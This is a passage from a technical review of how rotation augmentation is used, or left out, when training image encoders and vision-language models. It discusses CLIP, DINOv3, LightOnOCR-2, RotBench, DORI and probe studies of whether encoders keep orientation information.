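| LightOnOCR-2 | 2026 | 43 million pages | shears, shifts, scaling, rotations, quarter-turns, grid distortions | stated |
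| JWST galaxy model | 2026 | 1.4 million images | crops, flips, rotations up to 45° | stated |
| Polis | 2026 | 12,759 city scenes | turns about the vertical, tilts up to 2.8°, flips, scaling | stated |

Newer CLIP-type models such as SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder may treat rotation differently from these recipes, and so may the open vision-language models Qwen, InternVL, Gemma and Molmo. Companies with closed models seldom publish their augmentation settings. A model may have been trained with rotation even if its technical report doesn't mention it.

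Models also reuse parts of earlier models. LightOnOCR-2 started with the language model Qwen3 and the vision encoder of Mistral-Small-3.1, which turns an image into features. Its tolerance for rotated pages may therefore come partly from an earlier training run with a different recipe. Liu and colleagues took many of SiCLIP's layers from an existing model and kept them fixed, so training on rotated images changed only the new layers.

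### Small rotations through RandAugment

RandAugment is a common way to add small rotations to general-purpose training, especially on ImageNet. For each image, it usually picks two operations at random from a list of 14 and applies them at a preset strength. Most of the operations change colour, brightness or sharpness. Five are geometric: rotation, horizontal and vertical shear, and horizontal and vertical shifts. In common implementations, the strongest setting rotates an image by 30 degrees in either direction and shears it by a factor of 0.3.

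Even with RandAugment, most training images stay level. If the program makes two independent draws from the 14 operations, the chance of picking rotation at least once is

1 − (13/14)² = 0.14

The chance of picking rotation or one of the two shears is 1 − (11/14)², or 38%. Over Liu and colleagues' 32 epochs, each photograph would be rotated about four times. They describe 31 operations rather than 14, which would make rotation rarer. This training could help with small tilts, but it doesn't train a network on sideways or upside-down pictures.

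### Captions that depend on orientation

One reason to leave rotation out is that a caption may describe how something is oriented. CLIP trains on batches of 32,768 pictures with their captions. Training compares every picture with every caption, raising the similarity of the true pairs and lowering that of the other billion or so combinations. Any visible detail that helps to distinguish the true pairs is therefore useful, including orientation.

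Suppose a batch contains one photograph captioned "canoe on the beach" and another captioned "canoe upside down on the beach". Orientation helps to match each picture with its caption, and in a tight crop there might be little else to tell the two apart. Rotating the first photograph by 180 degrees while keeping its caption would teach the network that an upside-down canoe fits the plain caption.

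Mason and colleagues argue that CLIP's training encourages the image encoder to preserve orientation because captions may mention it. This is their explanation of the model's behaviour, and CLIP's developers did not give it as their reason for using so little augmentation.

The problem is probably small for most captions, which name what is in the picture without saying which way up it is. Left-right flips create a similar mismatch when a caption mentions left or right. In *Scaling (Down) CLIP* (Li, Xie and Cubuk, 2024), cropping and flipping still improved a CLIP model's accuracy at naming objects, but that task seldom depends on telling left from right.

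Adding a second training task would avoid the conflict. In *SLIP*, Mu, Kirillov and colleagues (2021) trained a network both to match pictures with captions and to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture. The picture for the caption task was only resized and cropped, keeping at least half its area. The other two copies had stronger augmentation and never had to match a caption. A developer could rotate only those copies, leaving every caption with an upright picture. Mu and colleagues did not try this, and their method needs about three times as much memory for the network's intermediate results as CLIP.

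Another possible reason to leave rotation out is that some tasks need orientation information. Mason and colleagues tested how much of it existing models keep. They made pairs of pictures in which the second showed either the first object from another angle or its mirror image. A small classifier had to tell the two cases apart using a model's internal features. OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 did better than the supervised ViT, and the information was usually strongest in the middle layers. With block figures rotated freely in three dimensions, only the largest DINOv3 model had any success.

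DINOv2 and DINOv3 are trained to produce similar features for an image and its left-right flip, yet their middle layers still distinguished objects from their mirror images. Training a model to tolerate a transform therefore need not erase information about it from every layer. Rotation training might also leave orientation information in the middle layers, but the experiment cannot show this directly because none of these models is known to have been trained with rotation.

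### Large datasets and repeated images

CLIP's developers wrote that they kept their training recipe simple because, with 400 million image-text pairs, overfitting was "not a major concern". Mu and colleagues agree that so much data reduces the need for augmentation, and found that augmentation mattered more with a smaller dataset. When they trained their own CLIP on 15 million captioned images, changing mainly the augmentation raised its zero-shot ImageNet accuracy from 31.3% to 34.6%. Zero-shot means that the model picked the best-fitting class name without having trained on ImageNet's labels.

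Li and colleagues tested augmentation in CLIP training more thoroughly. They took four subsets of a collection of 3.4 billion English image-text pairs and trained on each for 30 epochs. Their baseline only resized the images, while the other runs used cropping and flipping, RandAugment, or a heavier variant called Stacked RandAugment. All three augmentations raised zero-shot accuracy. With Stacked RandAugment, a model trained on 25 million pairs did about as well as one trained on 50 million without augmentation.

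Augmentation lowered zero-shot accuracy when training lasted only one epoch. A plausible explanation is that a network trained on each image only once has no chance to memorise it, so augmentation removes detail without preventing any overfitting. The single-epoch result in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* fits this explanation.

By this measure, the number of passes through the data matters as much as the number of images. CLIP's training made 32 passes through its 400 million pairs, or 12.8 billion presentations. That is much closer to the conditions in which Li and colleagues found that augmentation helped than to those in which it hurt. DINOv3's main training stage lasted one million steps with 4,096 images each, or about 4.1 billion presentations. A tenth of those presentations came from ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, so each photograph was shown about 320 times, while the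 other images were shown about twice on average.

None of this shows whether large runs need rotation. Li and colleagues tested their models on ordinary photographs, drawings and other styles, but not on rotated pictures. Preventing overfitting and learning to tolerate rotation are separate aims. A model trained on a billion upright photographs may avoid overfitting but still fail on sideways ones, because its training set contains almost none.

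The argument from dataset size is weaker still for DINOv2 and DINOv3, because augmentation is part of the training task. For each image, the DINOv3 program makes two large crops and eight small ones. One copy of the network, the teacher, processes only the large crops, and a second copy, the student, processes all ten. Training adjusts the student to reproduce the teacher's output, and the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. Without labels, the differences between crops largely determine what the network learns to ignore. Cheng and colleagues write that the same method's augmentations define "the invariances the encoder learns".

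Cropping changes an object's position and apparent size but leaves it the same way up, so this task doesn't directly train the network to tolerate rotation. DINOv3 also multiplies the position coordinates of the image patches by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, so a patch at (0.4, 0.2) might get the coordinates (0.6, 0.3). This helps the network handle different image sizes and shapes, but each patch stays in the same direction from the centre.

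The computation required may also discourage developers from testing rotation. *DINOv2* (2023) puts a single pre-training run of its largest model at 22,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and the whole project at around 200,000 GPU-days. A proper comparison would need two runs that differ only in rotation. Comparing smaller models would take less computation, but Tuggener and colleagues' ImageNet results showed that the loss on upright images can vary considerably with network size.

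### Whether the data already contain rotated images

Augmentation would be unnecessary if large collections already contained enough rotated pictures. The best test of this idea is *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, which examined what networks learn from ImageNet and how its photographs vary. It used ResNet-18 (a small convolutional network) and a vision transformer.

The first experiment compared trained networks with untrained ones. For each transform, the researchers calculated

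invariance = (b − d) / b

where d is the distance between a network's features for an image and for its transformed copy, and b is the distance between its features for one image and for a transformed copy of a different image. If b is 0.8 and d is 0.2, the score is 0.75, and a perfectly invariant network would score 1. Dividing by b serves the same purpose as in the measure used by Kvinge and colleagues.

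Training on ImageNet increased invariance to shifts and to changes in colour and brightness, but reduced invariance to rotation and shear. The usual cropping and flipping had no clear effect on either. If ImageNet contained many rotated copies of similar objects, training would probably have increased invariance to rotation.

The second experiment looked for transforms that explain the differences between photographs of the same class. The researchers took two photographs of, say, the same breed of dog and measured the similarity s of their features. They then transformed one of the photographs and measured the new similarity s′. The relative change is

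(s′ − s) / s

If rotating one of two photographs raises their similarity from 0.50 to 0.52, the 4% increase suggests that they differ partly by a rotation. The researchers tried many geometric and appearance transforms at several strengths.

No transform raised similarity for every class. The best transform for each class raised it by 3.4% on average. Of these best transforms, 78% changed appearance and 22% were geometric, although the list contained about equal numbers of each. Among the geometric options alone, leaving the photograph unchanged was best for 64% of the classes.

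Textiles and similar objects were the main exception. For classes such as velvet, wool, handkerchief and envelope, rotation was the best single transform. A piece of cloth has no natural top, and people photograph it from any side.

The method may understate rotation somewhat. Blur and empty corners could lower the similarity even if the two photographs differ by a rotation. The measurement also relies on a network trained on mostly upright images, whose features for a rotated photograph may be poor. But the two experiments agree, and neither suggests that ImageNet contains much variation in orientation.

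Web collections are far larger and less carefully selected than ImageNet, so they might contain more rotated pictures. If, for illustration, 1% of CLIP's pictures were rotated by random angles, that would be 4 million, three times as many pictures as ImageNet has altogether. But CLIP's developers gathered the pictures through 500,000 search queries, with at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each. At a rate of 1%, each query would supply no more than 200 rotated pictures, spread over the full circle. Zhou and colleagues found that tolerance for rotation carries over poorly from common classes to rare ones, so a large total might not help with unusual objects.

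The share of rotated images also depends on who takes them. Maina and colleagues studied photographs taken by blind and partially sighted people and found that wrongly oriented text was common, but photographs people choose to publish are probably upright much more often. A detector like the one Goswami and colleagues trained for documents could estimate the share in a web collection, although it would first need training on photographs.

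Pre-trained models give indirect evidence that their training data do not vary enough in orientation to make them reliable. In *What DINO saw*, DINOv2 did much worse on images rotated by 90 degrees. The networks that Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested were vulnerable to small rotations and shifts, despite training sets of up to 300 million images.

### Runs that do rotate

LightOnOCR-2 was trained with the broadest mix of geometric transforms. The model transcribes images of pages, and turning a page doesn't change its text. Taghadouini and colleagues used 43 million pages, with small shears, slight rotations, shifts and changes of size, quarter-turns and mild distortions of the page grid. They also made some pages look like poor scans, for example by thickening or thinning the letters.

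Each page had a 22% chance of receiving at least one of these changes, so about 9.5 million of the 43 million pages would change in each pass. The share rotated must be lower, because rotation was only one of the options. Leaving most pages unaltered is a sensible precaution, as it was for image classifiers. Taghadouini and colleagues used stronger changes on blank pages, for which the correct output is always empty.

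Quarter-turns need more care in the version of LightOnOCR-2 that also reports where pictures lie on the page. The text in the correct answer stays the same, but the coordinates have to turn with the page. The model gives the corners of each picture on a scale from 0 to 1,000. If a page turns clockwise by 90 degrees, a point at (x, y), measured from the top left, moves to (1,000 − y, x). A picture that stretched from (100, 200) to (300, 400) then stretches from (600, 100) to (800, 300).

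LightOnOCR-2 scored 83.2 on OlmOCR-Bench, a test of document reading, ahead of much larger models. Its training also used more data, sharper images and a later stage of reinforcement learning, so the score doesn't show how much the rotations contributed.

Cheng and colleagues trained a small vision transformer with the DINOv2 method on 1.4 million JWST images, and rotated the images because a galaxy has no right way up. They rotated each view by a random angle of up to 45 degrees with a probability of one half, then flipped it left to right and top to bottom, each also with a probability of one half. Flipping a view in both directions is the same as a half-turn, so two views of one galaxy can differ by any angle, even though no view is turned by more than 45 degrees before the flips.

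They also tried to avoid the black corners that rotation creates by rotating images 128 pixels wide and then cropping them to the central 100 pixels. Geometrically, small black slivers remain when the angle exceeds about 20 degrees. At 45 degrees, they cover about 2% of the cropped image, compared with 17% without the extra margin. This precaution is easy whenever the original picture extends beyond the part used for training, but the ImageNet experiments of Engstrom and colleagues lacked it.

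City scans have an arbitrary compass direction but a definite up and down. Rusnak and colleagues therefore rotated their scenes freely about the vertical axis but tilted them by no more than 2.81 degrees. At that angle, the top of a 100-metre tower moves sideways by about 5 metres. Larger tilts would turn level streets into slopes and make height less useful for telling a roof from a road.

Like Cheng and colleagues, they trained on several views of each scene. They always rotated the two smaller views but rotated the large one only half the time. The model did better than the models it was compared with on broad city scenes and worse on detailed scans of façades and streets. It also differed from them in data, network and training task, so the choice of rotations may have contributed little to either result.

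Rusnak and colleagues report that Utonia, an earlier model for 3D scans, was trained with both kinds of rotation in a single run. Its developers rotated individual objects in every direction, but rotated whole scenes only around the vertical axis, with the same slight tilt as in Polis. A 3D model of a chair may be in any orientation, whereas the chairs in a scanned room stand on the floor.

In all of these specialised runs, the developers used only rotations that leave the correct output unchanged or alter it in a known way. They used the largest angles where the original orientation was arbitrary. For a general-purpose photograph model, the same reasoning would support small tilts, which are common in hand-held pictures and seldom contradict a caption. The case for quarter-turns and half-turns is weaker. They would prepare the model for pictures that arrive sideways or upside down, but also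 remove a useful clue from the much larger number that arrive upright.

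## Rotation training in models that answer questions about images

Vision-language models answer questions less accurately when the picture is rotated 90 degrees. In one set of tests from 2026, accuracy fell by between 2 and 38 percentage points. Models from 2025 were also poor at distinguishing left rotations from right rotations. Training on rotated pictures has so far done little to reduce that confusion, and very few researchers have measured whether it makes answers to ordinary questions more reliable.

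### From the picture to the reply

An open model such as LLaVA has three parts. The encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each into a list of numbers. A small network called the projector converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and the question together. In LLaVA-1.5 the encoder is a CLIP model, which produces 576 lists of 1,024 numbers each, or about 590,000 numbers per picture.

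Training usually has two stages, as *V-GIFT* (2026) explains. The first trains the projector on pictures with captions while the encoder stays fixed. The second, called instruction tuning, uses pictures with questions and answers. For a picture I, a question x and an answer made up of the words y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

−Σ log p(yⱼ | y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁, x, I)

If the answer is the single word "dog" and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. LLaVA's encoder stays fixed in this stage too, so instruction tuning can change how the language model uses the encoder's output but not the output itself. Some newer models, such as OneVision-1.5, train all three parts.

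A model learns different things from rotated pictures depending on the answers paired with them. Geometric augmentation rotates a photograph of a dog and keeps the answer "dog", which trains the model to give the same answer regardless of rotation. If the question asks for the angle instead, the model is trained to detect the rotation.

### Whether the answer survives a quarter-turn

In *When Relations Break*, Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about how the things in a picture relate. They used three existing sets of questions and rotated every picture 90 degrees clockwise. The table shows accuracy on the upright and rotated pictures.

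| Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reefknot, yes/no | 76.6% → 73.0% | 75.4% → 71.7% | 72.3% → 65.2% |
| Reefknot, multiple choice | 88.5% → 82.6% | 86.1% → 80.9% | 80.1% → 73.3% |
| R-Bench, yes/no | 80.2% → 78.5% | 76.0% → 48.9% | 79.7% → 72.7% |
| MMRel, yes/no | 89.8% → 58.8% | 90.9% → 53.3% | 64.0% → 30.5% |

Most of the drops were between 2 and 7 points, but all three models lost more than 30 points on MMRel, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 27 on R-Bench.

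The largest drops may partly reflect the scoring. Shin and colleagues kept the correct answers for the upright pictures, reasoning that people mentally turn a picture back before judging it. If a cup stands to the left of a plate, a clockwise quarter-turn puts the cup above the plate. A model that then answers "no" to "Is the cup to the left of the plate?" is right about the picture as shown but gets no credit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 30.5% on MMRel, well below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes/no questions, so it either often answered for the turned picture or often gave no usable answer.

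Rotation lowered accuracy on MMRel far more than poor image quality did. GPT-5.1 still scored between 85.5% and 87.3% on images with blur, random noise, coarse pixels or oversaturated colours. But on Reefknot's multiple-choice questions about what is visible in the picture, blur alone lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 62.2%.

Five smaller open models lost between 0 and 6 points on R-Bench, and the direction of the turn made almost no difference. DeepSeek-Janus scored 64.66% whether the pictures were upright or turned in either direction. A model that answered "yes" to everything would also score the same on all three, so the unchanged score doesn't prove that DeepSeek-Janus can handle rotation.

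Telling GPT-5.1 in the prompt how the picture had been rotated hardly helped, but rotating the picture back first worked much better. To do this, Shin and colleagues used a small orientation detector that was right on more than 99% of Reefknot pictures. After correction, GPT-5.1 scored 95.0% on multiple-choice questions about actions and 73.8% on those about visible features, compared with 95.4% and 74.1% on the upright pictures. Correction therefore restored nearly all the lost accuracy on Reefknot, though Shin and colleagues call it a partial remedy. They did not report results for correction on MMRel, where rotation had reduced accuracy most.

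### Recognising how a picture has been turned

RotBench directly tests whether models can recognise a photograph's orientation. Niu and colleagues chose 350 photographs of people, everyday life and landscapes, leaving out pictures that look much the same at several angles, such as a plain tabletop seen from above. They asked models whether each photograph had been turned anticlockwise by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, using a set of 300 for the cheaper models and a set of 50 for the more expensive ones.

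The human scores come from the set of 50. One person had marked these photographs as doubtful, and three others then tried to name the angle at all four orientations. Niu and colleagues dropped any photograph that at least two of the three got wrong. This selection partly explains the human scores, though these were not the easiest photographs to begin with.

The table gives accuracy on the set of 50, when the models answered without step-by-step reasoning in the prompt. Guessing would score 25%.

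| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | 90° and 270° added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 196% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% | 100% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% | 72% |

The totals in the last column don't suggest that any of the models can tell a 90-degree rotation from a 270-degree one. Suppose a model always detects that a picture is on its side but guesses which way, answering "90" in a share p of cases. It will be right on a share p of the pictures turned by 90 degrees and 1 − p of those turned by 270, so the two scores add up to 100%. Only a higher total would suggest that the model can tell the two apart. GPT-5's total is exactly 100%, and the other models' totals are lower.

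Asking the models to reason step by step mostly changed which angle they guessed. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 63% to 88% at 90 degrees and fell from 19% to 3% at 270 degrees. The sum of GPT-5's accuracies at the two angles rose to 110%, which is within the margin of error for 50 photographs.

Niu and colleagues then asked only whether a picture had been turned clockwise or anticlockwise. GPT-4o got 289 of 600 right and Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 293, both slightly below half. Both models answered "anticlockwise" most of the time. GPT-5 did better on a smaller version of this test, so trouble telling the two directions apart can't fully explain its RotBench scores.

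Extra information about the picture, such as captions, depth maps and object outlines, did not consistently improve accuracy. The clearest gain came from showing Gemini 2.5 Pro the picture with three copies rotated further, and telling it to find one whose orientation it recognised and work out the original's rotation from it. Its accuracy rose to 71% for pictures rotated 90 degrees and 74% for those rotated 270 degrees.

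These scores are for models from 2025. There appear to be no published RotBench results for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the Claude 5 series, and newer models may do much better. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, where AI agents draw floor plans from photographs of apartments, Gemini 4 Carbon matched the human score of 0.586 and older Gemini models ranked lower. That test measures general spatial skill, so it can't show whether newer models still confuse 90 and 270 degrees.

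### Voting over four copies

Voting can correct for this confusion without any training. Niu and colleagues made four copies of each picture, turned by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and asked the model for the angle of each copy. They then subtracted the added turn from each answer and took the most common result.

Suppose a model recognises upright and upside-down pictures but answers "90" for any picture on its side. The table shows what happens with a picture turned by 270 degrees.

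| Added turn | Angle of the copy | Model's answer | Answer minus added turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 270° | 90° | 90° |
| 90° | 0° | 0° | 270° |
| 180° | 90° | 90° | 270° |
| 270° | 180° | 180° | 270° |

Three of the four results are 270 degrees, so the vote is right even though the model never gives that answer itself.

With voting, GPT-4o's accuracy at 270 degrees rose from 21% to 86%, and its average over the four orientations rose from about 65% to 85%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained less, because it recognised almost no upside-down pictures. Its average rose from about 43% to 54%, but its accuracy on upright pictures fell from 95% to 54%. Each model scored about the same at every orientation, because the vote uses the same four copies whatever the picture's original orientation.

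Each answer takes four runs of the model, and the method works only if the possible angles are known in advance. Covering every whole degree this way would take 360 runs.

### Training a model to name the angle

Niu and colleagues also tried to teach the task to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained it on 1,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and tested it on the 300-image RotBench set. They didn't train on the unused photographs from RotBench's source because some closely resembled the test images.

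Accuracy on upright pictures stayed high throughout training. On upside-down pictures, it rose from 5% before training to around 80%, where it levelled off after the model had processed about 7,000 training images, counting repeats. At 90 and 270 degrees, accuracy kept rising and falling, and each gain at one angle came with a loss at the other.

A model would behave this way if it had found no usable difference between 90 and 270 degrees. A training example with the answer "90" would make it say "90" more often for every sideways picture, and an example with the answer "270" would reverse the change. Niu and colleagues suggest that training moves between two local optima, and that the encoder may limit what the model can learn.

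The experiment used only one model, with 7 billion parameters, and 1,000 photographs, so it doesn't show whether training could solve the problem. A larger model or more varied pictures might have been enough. The model was also rewarded and tested only on naming angles, so the experiment doesn't show whether training improves its answers to other questions about rotated pictures, which is the aim of geometric augmentation.

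*V-GIFT* examines whether learning to name a picture's rotation angle also improves a model's use of visual detail in general. A model can guess the answers to many training questions from the wording alone, but it has to look at a randomly rotated picture to name the angle. The method therefore mixes rotation questions into instruction tuning, along with two other tasks that need no human labels: matching points in a greyscale picture to their original colours, and finding the same point on an object in two pictures.

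These tasks added 10% to the training data for two versions of LLaVA-1.5 and 3% for OneVision-1.5. Average accuracy on four visual benchmarks rose by 0.9 points for both LLaVA versions and by 1.2 points for OneVision-1.5. Adding 3% more ordinary questions to OneVision-1.5's training gave no gain. One LLaVA version gained 2.2 points when trained with LoRA, which changes only a small set of added weights.

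Training on rotation questions alone raised the same LLaVA version's average from 57.8% to 58.2%. With all three tasks, its average varied by about 0.6 points between training runs, so the effect of rotation alone is uncertain. Moving the three tasks to a separate stage after instruction tuning had a much larger effect, lowering the average to 39.9% because the model lost much of its ability to follow ordinary instructions. None of the benchmarks measures accuracy on rotated pictures or the ability to identify the angle, so *V-GIFT* doesn't show whether the model learned either skill from the rotation questions.

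*SSL-R1* (2026) uses a similar task in reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards correct answers. The model sees a picture with a rotated copy and has to give the angle between them. It can do this by comparing the two, without knowing which way up the scene should be.

More training examples may help with orientation in a broader sense. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) introduced DORI, a benchmark of 33,656 questions about 13,652 images. Most of the questions concern objects, such as which way a car faces, how far a chair has turned between two pictures, or whether two people face each other. The best of 24 models scored 54.2% on the coarser questions and 45.0% on those that ask for finer distinctions. Human experts scored up to 92% on a sample with fewer answer options, about 20 points higher than the best model tested on it.

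Tasnim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 27,000 DORI examples and improved its accuracy on 7,000 new ones by 37 to 43 points. The model made smaller gains on most other spatial benchmarks, though it gained 27 points on judging whether objects are parallel. The DORI task closest to RotBench remained difficult. In it, the model must judge whether something is in its usual upright orientation and what turn or flip would restore it. In a related training run, the model averaged 70.7% on coarse questions overall but only 42.9% on this task.

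Mithila (2026), in *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models*, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to give the same description of an image at every angle, using 24 examples made from rotated copies of four photographs. Mithila reports that the model's descriptions became 100% consistent across quarter-turns and that its accuracy on gender rose from about 70% to 100%. However, the test pictures were rotated copies of the same four photographs, so the results don't show whether the training works on new ones. A sample output also casts doubt on the perfect score, because it describes a young man in an olive-green knitted hat as a bearded man in a yellow hat.

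### Whether the encoder loses the angle

Niu and colleagues suggest that the confusion between 90 and 270 degrees may arise because the encoder's signal is too weak or because the language model doesn't use it. Tasnim and colleagues blame CLIP-style pre-training, which trains an encoder to match pictures with captions rather than to preserve geometry. Neither group measured how much orientation information the encoder's output contains.

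In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) used linear probes to estimate orientation from the encoder's output. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers the encoder produces, with weights chosen to predict some property of the picture. They used one probe for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are far apart as numbers but nearly the same direction. If the probes give 0.5 for the sine and −0.87 for the cosine, the angle is 150 degrees.

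The test images for LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B were six photographs, rotated in one-degree steps and cropped to remove the blank corners. For LLaVA-1.5 and 1.6, which take one picture at a time, a round patch showing a dog, a lizard or a train was pasted onto a background, and only the patch was rotated. Probes were trained on 80% of the pictures in each set and tested on the rest.

The probes' average error was below 3 degrees in every set. The models did far worse when asked for the angle. LLaVA-OneVision answered "90" for 149 of the 180 pictures of the dog, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so for 142. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that the encoders preserve orientation and that the failure must come later in the model.

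The result shows that the encoder keeps at least some information about the angle, but it is a weaker answer to RotBench than it seems. Each probe was trained and tested on rotated copies of the same picture. With a random split, about 96% of test copies were within one degree of a training copy, so a probe could do well by interpolating between neighbours. A language model, however, has to judge photographs it has never processed at any angle. The patch experiments suggest that this difference matters, since rotating the background made the estimates for the patch almost random.

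The sets of whole photographs also covered only half the circle, in 180 one-degree steps, so none could contain the same photograph turned by both 90 and 270 degrees. The patches covered the full circle, and the CLIP encoder's output clearly distinguished the two angles for them, though only for a known patch on a known background.

Gopinath and colleagues suggest that the language model may struggle because information about a picture's angle is spread so widely across its encoding. They replaced numbers in LLaVA-OneVision's encoding of one picture with the corresponding numbers from a picture at another angle. They had to replace about 540,000 of the 3.4 million numbers before the probe's estimate moved to the other angle. But a simple weighted sum was enough to recover the information, so spreading alone doesn't make it hard to use.

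*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), which studies objects that turn between two views, gives better evidence that language models fail to use available information. The strongest models detected almost every rotation but were near chance at estimating its size. When asked for an exact angle, models answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees at least 91.8% of the time, and they still favoured these angles when given no picture. This suggests that the preference comes from the language model. A linear probe on the models' internal features did better than the models' own answers. Adding a small component that reads a rough angle from these features and passes it to the model as text raised average accuracy by 7.9 to 12.6 points.

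Language models also have trouble predicting the effect of a rotation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, asked nine open models what a short string would look like after a half-turn, which changes "91" to "16", for example. When shown the strings, seven of the models could read at least 89% of them both before and after the turn, but the best model correctly predicted only 6.1% of the results from the original picture. Prediction was still much harder than reading when the researchers typed the string into the prompt instead of showing a picture, so the encoder can't be the only cause.

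The orientation detector that Shin and colleagues used was right on more than 99% of the Reefknot pictures, which they had rotated by either 90 or 270 degrees, so photographs usually contain enough information to tell the two angles apart. People could also name the angle in nearly all of the photographs tested from RotBench, a different set.

Mirror images may explain why 90 and 270 degrees are so much harder to tell apart than 0 and 180. A photograph turned 90 degrees anticlockwise has its top on the left. Flipping it left to right moves the top to the right, which gives the same image as mirroring the original photograph and then turning it 270 degrees anticlockwise. Most photographs look just as natural when mirrored, so an encoder that gave the same output for every picture and its mirror image would make the two angles impossible to tell apart. Flipping keeps upright pictures upright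 and upside-down ones upside down, so 0 and 180 degrees would remain easy to distinguish.

None of these studies tests this explanation. CLIP's training recipe contains no flips, although captions seldom require an encoder to record left and right. Mason and colleagues also found that the middle layers of DINOv2 and DINOv3 keep some information about mirror images, despite training with flips. A faint signal of that kind might be enough for a specially trained probe but not for a language model whose training rarely required it.

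### Keeping the answer while knowing the angle

Training a model to give the same answer at every angle can conflict with training it to recognise orientation. If an encoder were perfectly invariant to quarter-turns, the language model could only guess among the four angles and would be right 25% of the time. Further training of the language model could not raise this accuracy while the encoder stayed fixed.

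The conflict is less severe for the model as a whole because the question is part of its input. The same model can answer "dog" to "What animal is this?" at every angle and, when the picture is upside down, answer "180 degrees" to "How far has this picture been turned?" Instruction tuning that teaches it to answer "dog" at every angle does not require the encoder's output to stay the same. The risk of losing orientation information is greater if training acts directly on that output, for example by penalising differences between the features of rotated copies of an image.

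An equivariant encoder would avoid the conflict. In the earlier example of a filter with four rotated copies, the sum of the responses can identify the pattern, and the copy with the largest response gives the angle.

Ordinary augmentation may also preserve much of this information, as mild augmentation did in the *SEIS* experiments on image classifiers. It is unclear whether this would also be true of quarter-turns in a vision-language model.

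Training a model to identify an image's rotation angle encourages it to preserve information about orientation, but doesn't teach it to recognise an upside-down dog. A model also doesn't need to identify the angle to answer questions correctly. Gemini-2.5 Flash, for example, could read rotated receipts even though it couldn't reliably identify the angle.

A developer who wants both abilities could mix both kinds of example, keeping the answers to questions about content unchanged and using the angle as the answer to questions about rotation. The developer also has to decide whether "left", "right", "above" and "below" refer to the picture as shown or to the original scene. If they refer to the picture as shown, the training answer has to change from "left" to "above" when the picture is turned 90 degrees clockwise. If they refer to the original scene, as in the scoring by Shin and colleagues,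 the answer stays the same, but the model has to work out how the picture has been turned.
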